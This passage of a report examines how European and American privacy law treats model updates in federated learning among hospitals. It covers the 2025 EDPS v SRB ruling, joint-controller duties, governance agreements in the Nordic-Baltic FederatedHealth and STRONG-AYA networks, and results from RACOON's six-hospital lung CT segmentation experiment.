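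Lawyers can still disagree about which attacks are "reasonably likely". Malpetti and colleagues cite a review that found that many published attacks work only under unrealistic assumptions. A coordinator that tampers with the model, as in the radiology report experiment, would probably be breaking its contract. But the Board tells authorities to consider unintended access and technological developments, so a contract alone is not enough to rule out an attack as reasonably likely.

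### Personal data for one party but not for another

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that whether pseudonymised data count as personal data can depend on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, had found that Deloitte received personal data and that the SRB should have told the people concerned.

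The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually cited as EDPS v SRB, held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every person. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify anyone, the data may not be personal in that recipient's hands. But the duty to inform people arises when their data are collected, and the court assessed it from the collecting organisation's point of view. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) therefore had to inform people about the transfer whether or not the recipient, Deloitte, could identify them.

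The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical terms, so the ruling matters for hospitals too.

Suppose hospital A sends an update to a coordinator that has no patients of its own. Hospital A holds the records and could link the update to them, so the update may be personal data for A. The coordinator could argue that the update is not personal data for the coordinator, especially if secure aggregation hides A's contribution. That argument is weaker if the coordinator is another hospital that has treated some of the same patients. This is realistic, since Kuo and colleagues found that the member leading the consortium was usually the coordinator. In either case, hospital A should not assume that the ruling relieves it of telling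 patients who will receive the update.

The European Commission tried to write a test of this kind into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data, according to Millendorf, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission wanted to take account of the SRB judgment, but that EU member states removed the new definition in a February 2026 draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and noted that the draft also dropped a plan to let the Commission set rules on pseudonymisation.

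Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that a further draft of 21 May still left out the new test. The proposal was then still before the Council of member states. Dropping the test from the proposal does not reverse the judgment, so hospitals can rely on it, but they have to work out for each project what the recipient could do with the data.

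### The Munich and Rome pilot

A European pilot gives an idea of how cautious lawyers handle the question in practice. In *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation*, Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 48 patients who had received radiotherapy for cancer that had spread to the adrenal gland, 24 from a university hospital in Munich and 24 from one in Rome. Software split every value into shares and spread them over three servers, so no single party could read a patient's data. Researchers could obtain only results such as medians and frequency tables.

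A specialist law firm advised the team to treat this as pseudonymisation, not anonymisation. The hospitals therefore worked under arrangements much like those of an ordinary multi-centre trial, with a joint study protocol, a cooperation agreement, ethics approval for joint processing and written consent. The consent form stated that the hospital would share patients' data in pseudonymised form with named partners. Legal experts also advised against using the new method to justify asking patients for less consent than ordinary data sharing would require.

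The project took 14 months from proposal to first calculation, although uploading each hospital's data took about a second and calculating a median across both hospitals took 0.85 seconds. The data protection officers asked for full GDPR documentation in September 2023 and gave permission in October, four days after the team completed the 98 pages of documentation. Ballhausen and colleagues write that conventional data sharing would also have required most of the steps.

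Malpetti and colleagues cite the pilot as a case in which lawyers classed the exchange of model gradients as pseudonymisation. But the hospitals trained no model and exchanged no gradients, so the pilot is a precedent only by analogy. The analogy favours caution, because a coordinator can read an ordinary model update, whereas no single server in the pilot could read the shares. However, the law firm gave its advice before the SRB judgment, and a lawyer today might classify what each server operator holds differently.

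The pilot also provides little evidence about whether secure computation makes hospitals more willing to take part, because the partners had signed their cooperation agreement in July 2020, more than two years before anyone proposed using the method for this study.

*Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2021) takes the opposing legal view of a related method that combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption. It argues that the method processes anonymised data, which would reduce the administrative burden and let hospitals use the data for more purposes. But it still considers a joint-controller agreement necessary.

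### What joint controllers take on

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor, such as a cloud company, handles the data on a controller's instructions. Joint controllers make these decisions together. Members of a federation often choose the research question, the model and the training procedure together, so they may be joint controllers even if none of them sees another's records. In a 2018 case about Facebook pages, the Court of Justice ruled that a joint controller does not need access to the data.

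Joint controllers must agree who will inform patients and who will answer their requests, and must make the main points of the agreement available to patients. Patients can still exercise their rights against any of the controllers. If several controllers are responsible for the same damage, a patient can claim full compensation from one of them, so a hospital may have to pay first for harm that another member helped to cause and then recover that member's share.

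The coordinator's legal role depends on what it decides. Jacquemin writes that it may be a controller, a joint controller or a processor, and that the technical design alone does not determine which. A company that only runs the software the members have chosen is more likely to be a processor than one that also sets the research aims. The law firm in the Munich and Rome project advised naming the parties as joint controllers in future agreements.

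### The American position

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers that bill electronically, health insurers, and companies that handle patient information for them. It protects health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to do so. Its Privacy Rule does not mention model updates, so a hospital has to apply rules designed for records to them.

The rule offers two ways to show that information is no longer identifiable. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, full-face photographs and comparable images. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. An update has no field for a name or date, but a hospital would find it hard to rely on this method if it knew of a successful attack on its own set-up.

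The other method is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find, and document, that there is only a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify someone from the update, alone or combined with other information reasonably available to it. This resembles the approach in the SRB judgment and suits updates better than a list of identifiers, because the expert can consider batch size, secure aggregation and added noise. Parampottupadam and colleagues suggest evaluating secure aggregation and differential privacy for projects subject to HIPAA or the GDPR, but stress that compliance also depends on organisational safeguards and risk assessment.

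### What each classification requires

| Status of the update | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Joint-controller or data-sharing agreement, processor contract with any outside host, safeguards for transfers abroad | For research, patients' authorisation or a board's waiver; a business associate agreement with any company handling data for the hospital |
| Pseudonymised or partly de-identified | The same documents for the hospital, with possibly fewer duties for a recipient that cannot identify anyone | A data use agreement, if the update qualifies as a "limited data set" without direct identifiers |
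| Anonymous or de-identified | Written evidence of anonymity, plus contracts on ownership and use of the model | An expert's report or safe harbor check, plus contracts on ownership and use of the model |

Training inside the hospital uses identifiable records whether or not the update counts as patient data. A European hospital needs a legal basis for that use. It usually also needs ethics approval, and often a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients. An American hospital training a model for research normally needs patients' authorisation or a waiver to use these records. Calling the update anonymous therefore removes less paperwork than a project's supporters may expect.

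The classification matters more once the update has left the hospital. If the update is personal data, European rules on security, breaches and transfers abroad still apply when the recipient holds it. A patient may also ask to have their data erased, which is difficult when removing one record's influence requires retraining the model.

### How cautious a hospital should be

One argument for caution is that the risk depends heavily on the set-up. In Raggio and colleagues' system, the membership attack was nearly perfect without secure aggregation and much weaker with it, though both versions were federated learning and kept the scans on site. A lawyer told only that "the data stay in the hospital" cannot tell which version the hospital is joining. Attacks also improve, and a hospital cannot recall an update that someone has copied. Jacquemin advises a cautious reading of the law for these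 reasons, particularly for rare diseases and small groups of patients. Malpetti and colleagues also recommend a data-sharing agreement, even though they consider many attacks impractical.

The argument against treating every update as patient data is that doing so removes much of the legal advantage of federated training. If a hospital has to sign nearly all the agreements it would need to pool its records, its lawyers may reasonably ask why it should not pool them, especially since Diniz and colleagues found that pooled training was usually slightly more accurate. Federated training would still avoid a central database that someone could steal and give the hospital more control over how others use its records, but these security and governance benefits do not shorten the approval process.

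A blanket rule can also be out of proportion to the risk. Malpetti and colleagues note that when models are simple and enough patients are spread evenly across the members, the information exchanged may reveal no more than the summary statistics that researchers routinely publish. Some networks are more permissive, including RACOON, which classes models as non-patient data.

The evidence supports treating a single unprotected update as patient data, particularly when it comes from a few records or one training step. The evidence is weaker for a sum of updates from several large hospitals, or for a finished model that has withstood testing. If lawyers classify all of these the same way, a hospital gains no legal benefit from paying for secure aggregation or accepting the loss of accuracy from added noise. The EDPB's test and the SRB judgment both allow a lighter classification where the safeguards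 justify it, but the hospital must be able to document those safeguards.

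## Governance agreements in two European hospital networks

Whether or not updates legally count as patient data, hospitals in a federation need an agreement on matters that privacy law leaves open, such as who owns the model and what happens when a hospital leaves. Researchers have published little on what such an agreement should contain. Rebekah Eden and colleagues reviewed 39 studies to build a framework for governing federated learning in healthcare. Only seven dealt specifically with that subject, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025), and most concerned conventional machine learning. Another review, *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026), found that 16 of 38 studies explicitly discussed governance. Of those 16, 12 covered privacy protocols, and nine mentioned ethical review but gave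 little detail on how to carry it out.

Members of two European hospital networks have described their own governance agreements at greater length. Neither network had a comparison group without such an agreement. The accounts are useful evidence of what members had to negotiate, but they cannot show whether an agreement persuaded anyone to join, because they cover only organisations that joined.

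### What the Nordic-Baltic network trained

The Nordic-Baltic network FederatedHealth ran from 2022 to 2025. Its nine members were four universities, two hospital organisations and three companies in Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Estonia. They wanted to train language models on free text from patient records in all five countries' languages.

One planned model would find mentions of implants such as pacemakers, which can injure or kill a patient in an MRI scanner. According to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's project page, *FederatedHealth*, about 20 to 25% of patients at the Swedish hospital partner have an implant, and staff may have to read a whole record to identify the implant's model. Another planned model would detect harmful reactions to drugs. The funder Nordic Innovation's page, also titled *FederatedHealth*, describes the intended end product as a virtual data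 warehouse with different levels of access and a blockchain ledger.

The members reported much more modest experiments. Chomutare, Babic and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network*, trained a model to recognise disease names in a public collection of medical abstracts. They chose non-sensitive text so they could check the network before exposing patient records to it. The network had six sites, two of them in hospitals.

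After 20 rounds, the model's F1 score was 0.97 with two sites and 0.96 with four or six. F1 combines precision with the share of actual disease names the model found, and its maximum is 1. A two-site simulation also scored 0.97. Giving one site 90% of the data and the other 10% made no difference. These results are good evidence that the software and connections worked across borders. They provide little evidence of how the model would perform on patient notes, because the experiments used one uniform set of English texts, while the members' own records differed in language, format and quantity. In the project's last year, Chomutare, Barbic and colleagues (2025) gave the same technical conclusion in the journal version of the report.

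The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, the lead institution, described the project as among the first to apply federated learning to real-world health data in a sponsored article, *Five Nordic and Baltic countries take a major step toward the future*. Its only reference is the report on the public abstracts. The centre's list of selected publications includes work on removing names from Norwegian notes and on synthetic records, but no title mentions federated training on patients' notes. The network may have done such training, but its members have not listed a result.

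Peltonen and Chomutare nevertheless call the network a success because its members collaborated effectively. This is plausible as a claim about organisation, since the members agreed on common rules and connected six sites. But a network can succeed in this sense before any hospital has trained a shared model on its patients' records, the step hospitals are most reluctant to take.

### Where the three years went

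Configuring the firewalls alone took weeks. Each site followed its own security policy and needed someone who understood the code that every training job would run there. Chomutare and colleagues write that some sites lacked the right expertise. Peltonen and Chomutare add that every model update needs a security review and that several partners must negotiate every technical decision. Several teams had to do work that one engineer could have done on pooled data.

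The members also had to learn what their colleagues meant by ordinary terms. When a data scientist said "differential privacy", a clinician thought of patient confidentiality and a lawyer thought of Article 89 of the GDPR, which covers safeguards for research. A clinician who takes the term as a promise of confidentiality may approve a setting that guarantees less. "Data quality" had no shared meaning either, although the network's code of conduct made each member responsible for the quality of its data.

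The members spent months on this code and on a common data model. Under the code, they commit to comply with data protection law, secure their systems, disclose known biases in models and take responsibility for the effects of their contributions. Disputes are handled through a procedure in the consortium agreement. The code does not cover ownership, publication rights, compensation or withdrawal, and some of its duties, such as obeying the law, already applied to the members. Its main value may have been the discussion it required, since Peltonen and Chomutare write that it served as much to align the members' understanding as to set rules.

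Legally, the members acted as joint controllers, and each obtained the permits it needed in its own country. Peltonen and Chomutare describe such arrangements as "fragile constructs that hold only until tested". This one appears untested, since the reported experiments used no patient data.

Before the technical work began, *Barriers and Facilitators for Federated Health Data Networks* (2025) sorted the expected obstacles into six groups and ranked security and privacy concerns, along with technical infrastructure, as the most critical. Peltonen and Chomutare consider these forecasts accurate. The ranking partly conflicts with their argument that the main challenges are human, because firewalls and unequal computers are technical problems. These problems were slow to solve because independent organisations had to agree on each solution.

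This negotiation was expensive. Chomutare and colleagues wrote that the consortium's money was "not nearly enough", and Peltonen and Chomutare now advise spending most of a federation's budget on coordination, governance and explanation between disciplines. *A roadmap for federated learning projects using health data*, from the same collaboration, puts the training experiment fifth of six phases.

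### An open question about ownership, and a proposal for unequal partners

Peltonen and Chomutare ask who holds the rights to a model trained on data from six institutions in five countries, but offer no answer. They doubt that existing proposals would satisfy technology transfer offices, which license universities' inventions. The network could postpone the question while its model only recognised disease names in public abstracts, but a model that found mentions of implants in five languages would have buyers. The members included a supplier of record systems and a health technology business, and the consortium planned to study whether its work was commercially viable.

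The members also differed widely in staff and equipment. Some sites might have a single graphics processor and others a large cluster. Peltonen and Chomutare propose dealing with this openly through tiers of participation:

| Tier | What the partner has | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full | Technical, clinical, legal and ethical expertise, computing power and data | Takes part in all the work and supports other partners |
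| 2. Contributing | Some of these | Takes on selected tasks, with help where needed |
| 3. Specialist | A particular skill, facility or dataset | Makes one focused contribution, which full partners help to integrate |

The tiers make joining easier. A children's hospital with valuable records but no data scientists could supply a dataset without building a full team. Kuo and colleagues found a similar division in larger consortia, where an inner circle made the decisions.

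That similarity is also a reason for caution. Peltonen and Chomutare warn that federated networks can concentrate power in institutions that already have it, and full partners would be well placed to design the model around their own needs. The tiers rank partners by what they can do, so the hospital with the rarest cases could end up in the lowest tier. Peltonen and Chomutare leave roles and responsibilities to negotiation and report no trial of the scheme. An agreement could reduce the danger by giving every hospital an equal vote and an equal right to use the model, whatever its tier.

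### STRONG-AYA and its four documents

STRONG-AYA, a network for people diagnosed with cancer between the ages of 15 and 39, has gone further with patient data. *A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems* (Stark, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network has data on 29,482 people from the Netherlands, France, Italy, Poland and Britain. Cancer is uncommon at these ages, and the types are often rare, so a single hospital sees few similar cases. The Netherlands Cancer Institute leads the network, and the EU's Horizon Europe research programme funds it.

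As in federated training, patient records stay on site, and each site sends only aggregate results to a central system. The members have agreed to begin with mental health and survival. The dashboards that would show the findings to clinicians and patients were still in development in November 2026.

Four kinds of document govern the network. Stark and colleagues do not match each one to a particular fear, but their description of the rules suggests the following:

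| Document | What it settles | Fear it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium agreement | Members' rights and duties, common principles, sharing of intellectual property | Stronger partners will take control or keep the benefits |
| Data protection impact assessment | The risks to patients and the safeguards against them | A leak will harm patients and bring legal penalties |
| Data access framework agreement | Who may see which results and request which analyses | Companies or other outsiders will use the data for their own ends |
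| Infrastructure service agreement | What the contractor that hosts the central system may do | The operator will gain power over the data or the research |

The consortium agreement matters most to a hospital that sees its dataset as an asset. Stark and colleagues acknowledge that members may feel they are losing "primacy over collected datasets", so nobody can use the data until the members have agreed on the analysis. A coordination committee, which includes patient advocates, sets the rules for proposing analyses and handles disputes. The network also expects members to be open about their motives for joining, which could reveal commercial interests early. The Netherlands Cancer Institute set up the committee, so smaller members still have to trust the lead institution to some extent. A commitment to share intellectual property also does not by itself determine who may license a prediction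 model.

An impact assessment has to consider what someone could learn from the results as well as from the records. Suppose an analysis finds depression in 12 of 40 patients, and the same analysis, repeated after one patient has joined, finds it in 13 of 41. Anyone who compares the two results can tell that the new patient has depression. STRONG-AYA's system therefore blocks, by default, analyses of fewer than ten cases and repeat analyses when fewer than ten cases have been added since the last one. Sites also remove birth dates and postcodes and replace other dates with intervals, such as the number of days since diagnosis.

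Stark and colleagues are more confident about privacy than the general evidence on federated learning allows. They write that an intruder could not re-identify patients even after decrypting the network's traffic. This may be true of averages over large groups, but attackers have recovered records from model updates in other systems. Jacquemin, who belongs to the consortium, is more cautious about such claims. Stark and colleagues also state that historical records must meet the conditions of consent, legitimate interest and anonymity all at once. Under the GDPR, consent and legitimate interest are alternative legal bases, and anonymous data is not covered, so a hospital's lawyer would want to read the assessment itself.

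The framework defines five levels of access. The international system's maintainers can change its code but, like technical staff at each site, cannot run analyses. Core members can look up descriptive statistics and propose research questions, but cannot enter a site's data store or run a query the consortium has not validated. Approved outsiders see a narrower range of statistics, and the public sees findings that the members have agreed to release. This separation prevents one person from both controlling the system and deciding which analyses it runs. The whole consortium might need to consider a drug company's request to analyse the use of particular medicines.

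The contractor that hosts the central system works for a fee and has no access to the data, no claim to intellectual property and no say in the research. Hospitals therefore don't have to send their results to a rival that leads the consortium, but someone has to keep paying the contractor. Stark and colleagues name long-term funding as a major challenge and mention subscriptions for some users as a possible source. They also considered creating a separate non-profit body in each country, as another European project, the Health Outcomes Observatory, is doing, but judged that this involved significant bureaucracy.

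STRONG-AYA has progressed further with patient data than the Nordic-Baltic network, but this may not be because its documents are more specific than the Nordic-Baltic code of conduct. STRONG-AYA's Polish and Italian branches each consist of one institution, its members are mostly specialist centres with a shared interest in a small group of patients, and its analyses are simpler than training a language model on clinical notes.

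### What a federation agreement has to settle

The gaps in the Nordic-Baltic code and the contents of STRONG-AYA's documents suggest seven clauses. The terms in the last column are illustrations.

| Clause | Question | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What may the members train, and for what use? | One named model; any new use needs every hospital's consent |
| Roles | Who runs the server, approves code and makes decisions? | An outside contractor runs the server; each hospital has one vote |
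| Ownership | Who may use, alter, license or sell the model? | Each member may use it for its own patients; a sale needs a two-thirds vote |
| Publication | Who may publish, and may a paper name a hospital's results? | Members have 30 days to comment; papers identify sites by code |
| Liability | Who pays for a leak, a harmful update or an injured patient? | The party at fault pays; if nobody can identify it, members pay in fixed shares |
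| Audit | Who may check that members and the coordinator follow the rules? | All members can read the logs; an outsider inspects the system each year |
| Exit | What do a departing hospital and the remaining members keep? | The hospital keeps the latest model; the others keep its past contribution |

Limiting an agreement to a narrow purpose reassures a hospital that fears later commercial use, but it means negotiating a new agreement for every project. STRONG-AYA instead keeps the same agreements in place and asks members to approve each analysis under them.

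For ownership, Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, drew on discussions with 15 experts from health, finance and energy. They distinguish equal ownership, ownership in unequal parts and ownership by a single party. Applied to hospitals A, B and C, which have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, these would divide a licence fee of €90,000 as follows:

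| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Shares by number of records | €9,000 | €27,000 | €54,000 |
| C is sole owner | €0 | €0 | €90,000 |

Many hospitals may care more about being able to keep using the model than about the fee. The agreement can let C own the model while giving A and B a permanent free licence to use it for their own patients. It should list the permitted uses in any case, because it is uncertain how far intellectual property law protects computer-calculated parameters.

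Barbereau and colleagues point to the research and development agreement, which parties in the EU can sign before work begins. It covers ownership and access, registration of rights, commercial use through licences, and what happens to intellectual property if the agreement ends. Signing early matters because whoever starts a federation tends to set its terms and bargaining positions change during training. Each new member usually improves the model's accuracy less than the one before, so founding hospitals may argue that latecomers deserve a smaller share. A hospital considering joining late will want to see a rule on this before it decides.

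Liability is harder to divide than income. *Federated Learning in Public Health* (2025) lists unclear liability for misdiagnosis among the barriers to wider use. If patients' data leak and a patient wins €90,000 from hospital A, the rules for joint controllers may require A to pay the whole sum first. A could then recover €60,000 from the other hospitals if liability is split equally, or €81,000 if it is split by number of records. Splitting by records would give C most of the risk as well as most of the income, so a large hospital may accept that formula for income but not for liability.

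A clause that makes the party at fault pay is fairer, but secure aggregation may prevent members from finding out whose update damaged the model, so they need fixed shares of liability as a fallback. If a doctor relies on the model and misses a tumour, the hospital that used it may also be responsible. The agreement could require each hospital to test the model on its own patients before using it in care. None of these terms can remove a patient's right to claim compensation.

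Agreements include publication clauses because researchers compete to publish first, as the Swiss interviews showed, and because a hospital may not want readers to know that the model performed worst on its patients. STRONG-AYA publishes all its papers with open access, which helps patients and outside researchers but makes it more important to agree beforehand on authorship and on whether to name sites.

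The members can agree that when a hospital leaves, the others will keep the model, retrain it without that hospital, or stop using it. Keeping the model is cheapest and is reasonable if the departing hospital also keeps a copy. Retraining may be necessary if a hospital turns out to have used records unlawfully, and the agreement could then charge that hospital for the work. Barbereau and colleagues suggest that members also decide who stores the model and how long each member has access to it, and the exit clause has to reflect those decisions.

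### A check against American hospital procedures

*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney, 2026) offers a way to test this list from the perspective of one hospital's security and AI staff. It proposes procedures for US academic medical centres, drawing on early work in a National Cancer Institute network. The procedures are illustrative, and nobody has validated them. Two contributors work for NVIDIA, and the paper uses the company's FLARE software as its example, which the Nordic-Baltic network also uses.

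An AI governance committee and the hospital's chief information security officer first rate the data and the model as high or low risk. The ratings determine how closely they examine the project:

| Data risk | Model risk | Review of the model | Security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, memorisation of records, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, minimum permissions, encryption of updates or differential privacy, or both |
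| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, minimum permissions |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, resistance to attack | Minimum permissions, extra scrutiny of project leaders and site administrators |
| Low | Low | Fast review | Minimum permissions |

A research model built from simple decision trees on de-identified records would get the fast review. Adding genomic data could raise the data risk to high. A language model that helps doctors make decisions from patient records would need every check. The matrix reserves resource-intensive protection for projects that need it, such as homomorphic encryption, which lengthened training by 20% and made messages 15 times as large in NVIDIA's own tests.

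These procedures make several of the seven clauses more specific. The purpose clause could require the members to test a model for bias and memorisation before it reaches patient data. The audit clause could name the files that each site must keep, including its permission and privacy settings and the qualifications of people in key roles. The roles clause has to cover individuals as well as institutions, because a recent US rule restricts access to bulk sensitive data, including genomic data, for people who live in certain countries or work for organisations there. A hospital could breach the rule if a project leader from another member extracted memorised genomic data from the model.

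McWeeney's matrix and list of files do not cover ownership, publication or exit, which security staff at one hospital cannot settle alone. For consortia, McWeeney suggests a central review led by the site with the most mature AI governance. This would save smaller hospitals money but would give one member, probably a large one, the power to approve or reject the others' models.

The procedures also reveal a conflict over outside code that a general clause on roles could easily leave out. The hospital that develops a model wants to send revised code to the other sites whenever training requires it. Administrators at those sites may see the code as a threat to their systems and patient data. If they refuse it, the developer has to wait for staff at every site to install each change. The developer also takes a risk, because an intruder at another site could copy or alter the code.

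STRONG-AYA makes its analysis code public, has local experts review it, and locks it before it runs. That works for academic statistics, but a company that treats its training code as a trade secret may not agree to publish it. The agreement would then need to name reviewers who can inspect the code in confidence and set a deadline for their review.

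## Federations of similar hospitals: RACOON and the Cancer AI Alliance

The Nordic-Baltic network brought universities, hospitals and companies together and then had to work out what each could contribute. RACOON in Germany and the Cancer AI Alliance in the United States began with hospitals that were already similar, as did most of the federations Kuo and colleagues heard about in interviews. RACOON's researchers have measured what members gained from training together and what a hospital would have gained by staying out. The American alliance has disclosed much less about its results, but technology companies pay for a large part of it, so it is relevant to whether money can overcome hospitals' reluctance.

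RACOON, the Radiological Cooperative Network, has a server in each of Germany's 38 university hospitals, with software for writing structured reports, outlining disease on scans and training models. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues connected six of these hospitals, in Berlin, Cologne, Essen, Frankfurt, Kiel and Munich, to a central server and trained a model on lung CT scans (*Real-world federated learning in radiology*, 2024).

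### What RACOON offered hospitals and their staff

Bujotzek and colleagues wrote a guide for other federations based on their experience. The first step is to find and persuade people with authority at each hospital who have a medical or technical interest in the project. Their hospital will have to supply computing power, network capacity and good data. In return, RACOON offered a better model, scientific acknowledgement and visibility.

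Hospital staff need persuading as well as their leaders, because the staff do most of the work. Radiologists have to outline disease on scan after scan, and IT staff have to install the software and open connections through the firewall. RACOON offered these people scientific credit and visibility of their own, which Bujotzek and colleagues count among their key solutions. They appear to have kept the promise, since each of the six hospitals has at least two people among the article's 20 authors.

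Authorship credit is easy for a coordinator to offer, and a hospital with a good model of its own can value it as much as a hospital with a poor one. It probably works best for a first experiment, because an IT department that has to keep a server running through years of routine studies will care less about credit after many papers.

The guide also advises federations to assess the amount, quality and variety of each hospital's data and to value its contribution accordingly. Bujotzek and colleagues mark the advice that comes from their own experience, but they leave this item unmarked and cite only earlier literature for it. RACOON therefore seems to have recruited its hospitals without contribution accounting (estimating how much each member's updates improved the model).

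It is unclear whether these offers persuaded any reluctant hospital. Bujotzek and colleagues do not describe one that first refused and later agreed. RACOON belongs to a federally funded network of university hospitals, which are easier to recruit than most hospitals because research is part of their work. The small number of hospitals in the training run does not prove reluctance, because RACOON may not have invited the other 32.

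### A separate contract for each hospital

RACOON drew up an individual contract with each hospital, covering matters such as data processing and ethics. This lets a hospital's lawyers settle their own objections without renegotiating the other hospitals' terms, but the coordinator has to negotiate many times and keep the contracts compatible. Further contracts settled another uncertainty by allowing the engineers who maintain the training software to work on hospital systems.

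In *Challenges in Implementing the Local Node Infrastructure*, Jacobs, Ehrengut and colleagues (2023) describe Leipzig's experience of joining RACOON. Leipzig was not among the six hospitals in the lung experiment. They write that differences between jurisdictions' data protection laws significantly hindered the search for a data-sharing agreement, and they suggest a joint-controller agreement as one way to settle the rules. RACOON replaces patients' identities with codes, and the keys that link the codes to people stay on each hospital's own servers.

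Leipzig's server rack had room for only one graphics processor. RACOON supplied its software in a format for one brand of virtual machine, but Leipzig used another, so staff had to convert it, which caused a delay. Jacobs and colleagues still recommend placing the server in the hospital's central IT system, which already has backups and security, even though the radiology department then loses some control over the server.

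RACOON also had to decide whether a trained model counts as patient data. Bujotzek and colleagues list this question as a legal hurdle, which they resolved by classing the shared models as non-patient data. One rule for the whole network meant that each hospital's lawyers didn't have to reach their own answers, on which they might have disagreed. It also made the finished model easier to distribute. The guide's suggestions include sending it to every hospital as a compressed file by mail, which few data protection officers would allow for patient records.

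The parties agreed on the classification among themselves, and the article doesn't describe any attempt to test it by attacking the models. The article appeared in October 2024, two months before the EDPB's opinion on when a model is anonymous. A hospital that joined today would need written evidence to support such a classification. RACOON has a reasonable argument for its federated model, because each update combined 250 training steps, which makes individual scans harder to reconstruct than if each update covered a single step.

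The argument is weaker for local models, each of which reflects only one hospital's patients. To evaluate the alternatives to federated training, the researchers had to test each hospital's local model on other hospitals' scans, so the hospitals had to share those models too.

### The lung scan experiment

All the scans showed disease, and the researchers balanced them across 20 lung conditions. The model had to outline three kinds of abnormality: consolidation, where fluid or tissue fills the air spaces; ground-glass opacity, a hazy area; and pleural effusion, fluid around the lung. Each hospital kept about a fifth of its scans for testing.

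The hospitals produced the correct answers in two ways. In Munich, Essen and Frankfurt, trained readers drew the outlines by hand under the supervision of experienced radiologists. In Berlin, Cologne and Kiel, an existing model drew the first outlines and people corrected them.

Training ran for 1,000 rounds. After each one, the coordinator averaged the hospitals' parameters, giving each hospital equal weight regardless of how many scans it had. Bujotzek and colleagues chose this method so that the training would serve every hospital's aims equally.

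The researchers compared these approaches:

| Approach | How it outlines disease on a scan | What a hospital has to send out |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | Uses a model trained only on the hospital's own scans | Nothing |
| Average of local predictions | Runs every hospital's local model and averages their predictions | Its finished local model, once |
| Federated model | Uses the model that the hospitals trained together | An update after every round |
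| Federated model combined with the local one | Averages the predictions of the federated model and the hospital's own | An update after every round |

In the last approach, if the hospital's own model gives one point in the scan a 30% chance of belonging to a pleural effusion and the federated model gives it 80%, the combined prediction is 55%. The researchers also tried combining the average of local predictions with the prediction of the hospital's own model in the same way.

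They used four measures of accuracy and treated them as equally important. One is the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. If the model and the radiologist each mark 100 millilitres and 47 millilitres coincide, the score is 0.47. An abnormality that the model misses completely scores 0, which pulls the average down. These are the scores of the best-ranked approach in each test:

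| Test | Best-ranked approach | Dice score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals with hand-drawn outlines | Federated combined with local | 0.47 | 0.43–0.52 |
| Three hospitals with corrected outlines | Federated combined with local | 0.41 | 0.40–0.51 |
| All six hospitals | Federated combined with local | 0.44 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Hospital left out of training, with its own model | Others' federated model combined with its own | 0.46 | 0.41–0.50 |
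| Hospital left out of training, without its own model | Others' federated model | 0.42 | 0.37–0.46 |

The second and third scores are near the bottom of their intervals, so small differences involving them mean little. The researchers used only the three hospitals with hand-drawn outlines for the two tests that left one hospital out.

Bujotzek and colleagues report that every joint approach did better than local models. They conclude that the benefits "clearly justify the investment", but this goes further than their evidence. They ranked the approaches on each measure at each hospital and averaged the ranks. Ranks show which approach came first but not by how much, and the main article gives scores only for the winners. The researchers also did not count the staff hours that the joint work required. A hospital director therefore can't tell from the article whether joining helped enough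 to justify the work.

The scores are also low for a tool that doctors might rely on. Bujotzek and colleagues call them comparable to other results for models without special tuning, and they used a low-resolution version of the model to save time. They intended the experiment as a proof of concept, so it is better evidence of how the approaches rank than of the accuracy a hospital could eventually expect.

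Averaging the predictions of locally trained models deserves more attention. It outperformed the local models alone and requires one exchange of files instead of 1,000 rounds. A hospital that hesitates mainly because of the technical work might accept this approach, although its lawyers would have to approve sharing its model outside the hospital. Federated training still ranked higher when all the hospitals took part.

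### Uneven gains and unhelpful newcomers

Bujotzek and colleagues found that hospitals with weak local models gained the most, both among the three hospitals with corrected outlines and among all six. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees complained about this unequal benefit, and the RACOON study measured it on real hospital data. To persuade hospitals whose own models already work well, RACOON has to rely more on its other incentives, such as authorship.

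Adding hospitals did not always help. The three hospitals with hand-drawn outlines scored 0.47 as a group, and the three with corrected outlines scored 0.41. All six scored 0.44 when they trained together, which is the midpoint of the two group scores, so merging the groups brought no visible gain on average. The largest distance between the model's outline and the expert's rose from an average of 128 millimetres in each separate group to 136 in the merged one, although the intervals overlap.

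Bujotzek and colleagues blame the different ways of drawing outlines. The corrected outlines consisted of more separate pieces than the hand-drawn ones, so the federated model learned from two inconsistent sets of outlines. They attribute the inconsistency to instructions that were not detailed enough, and now advise federations to write a full data specification and a glossary before anyone starts annotating.

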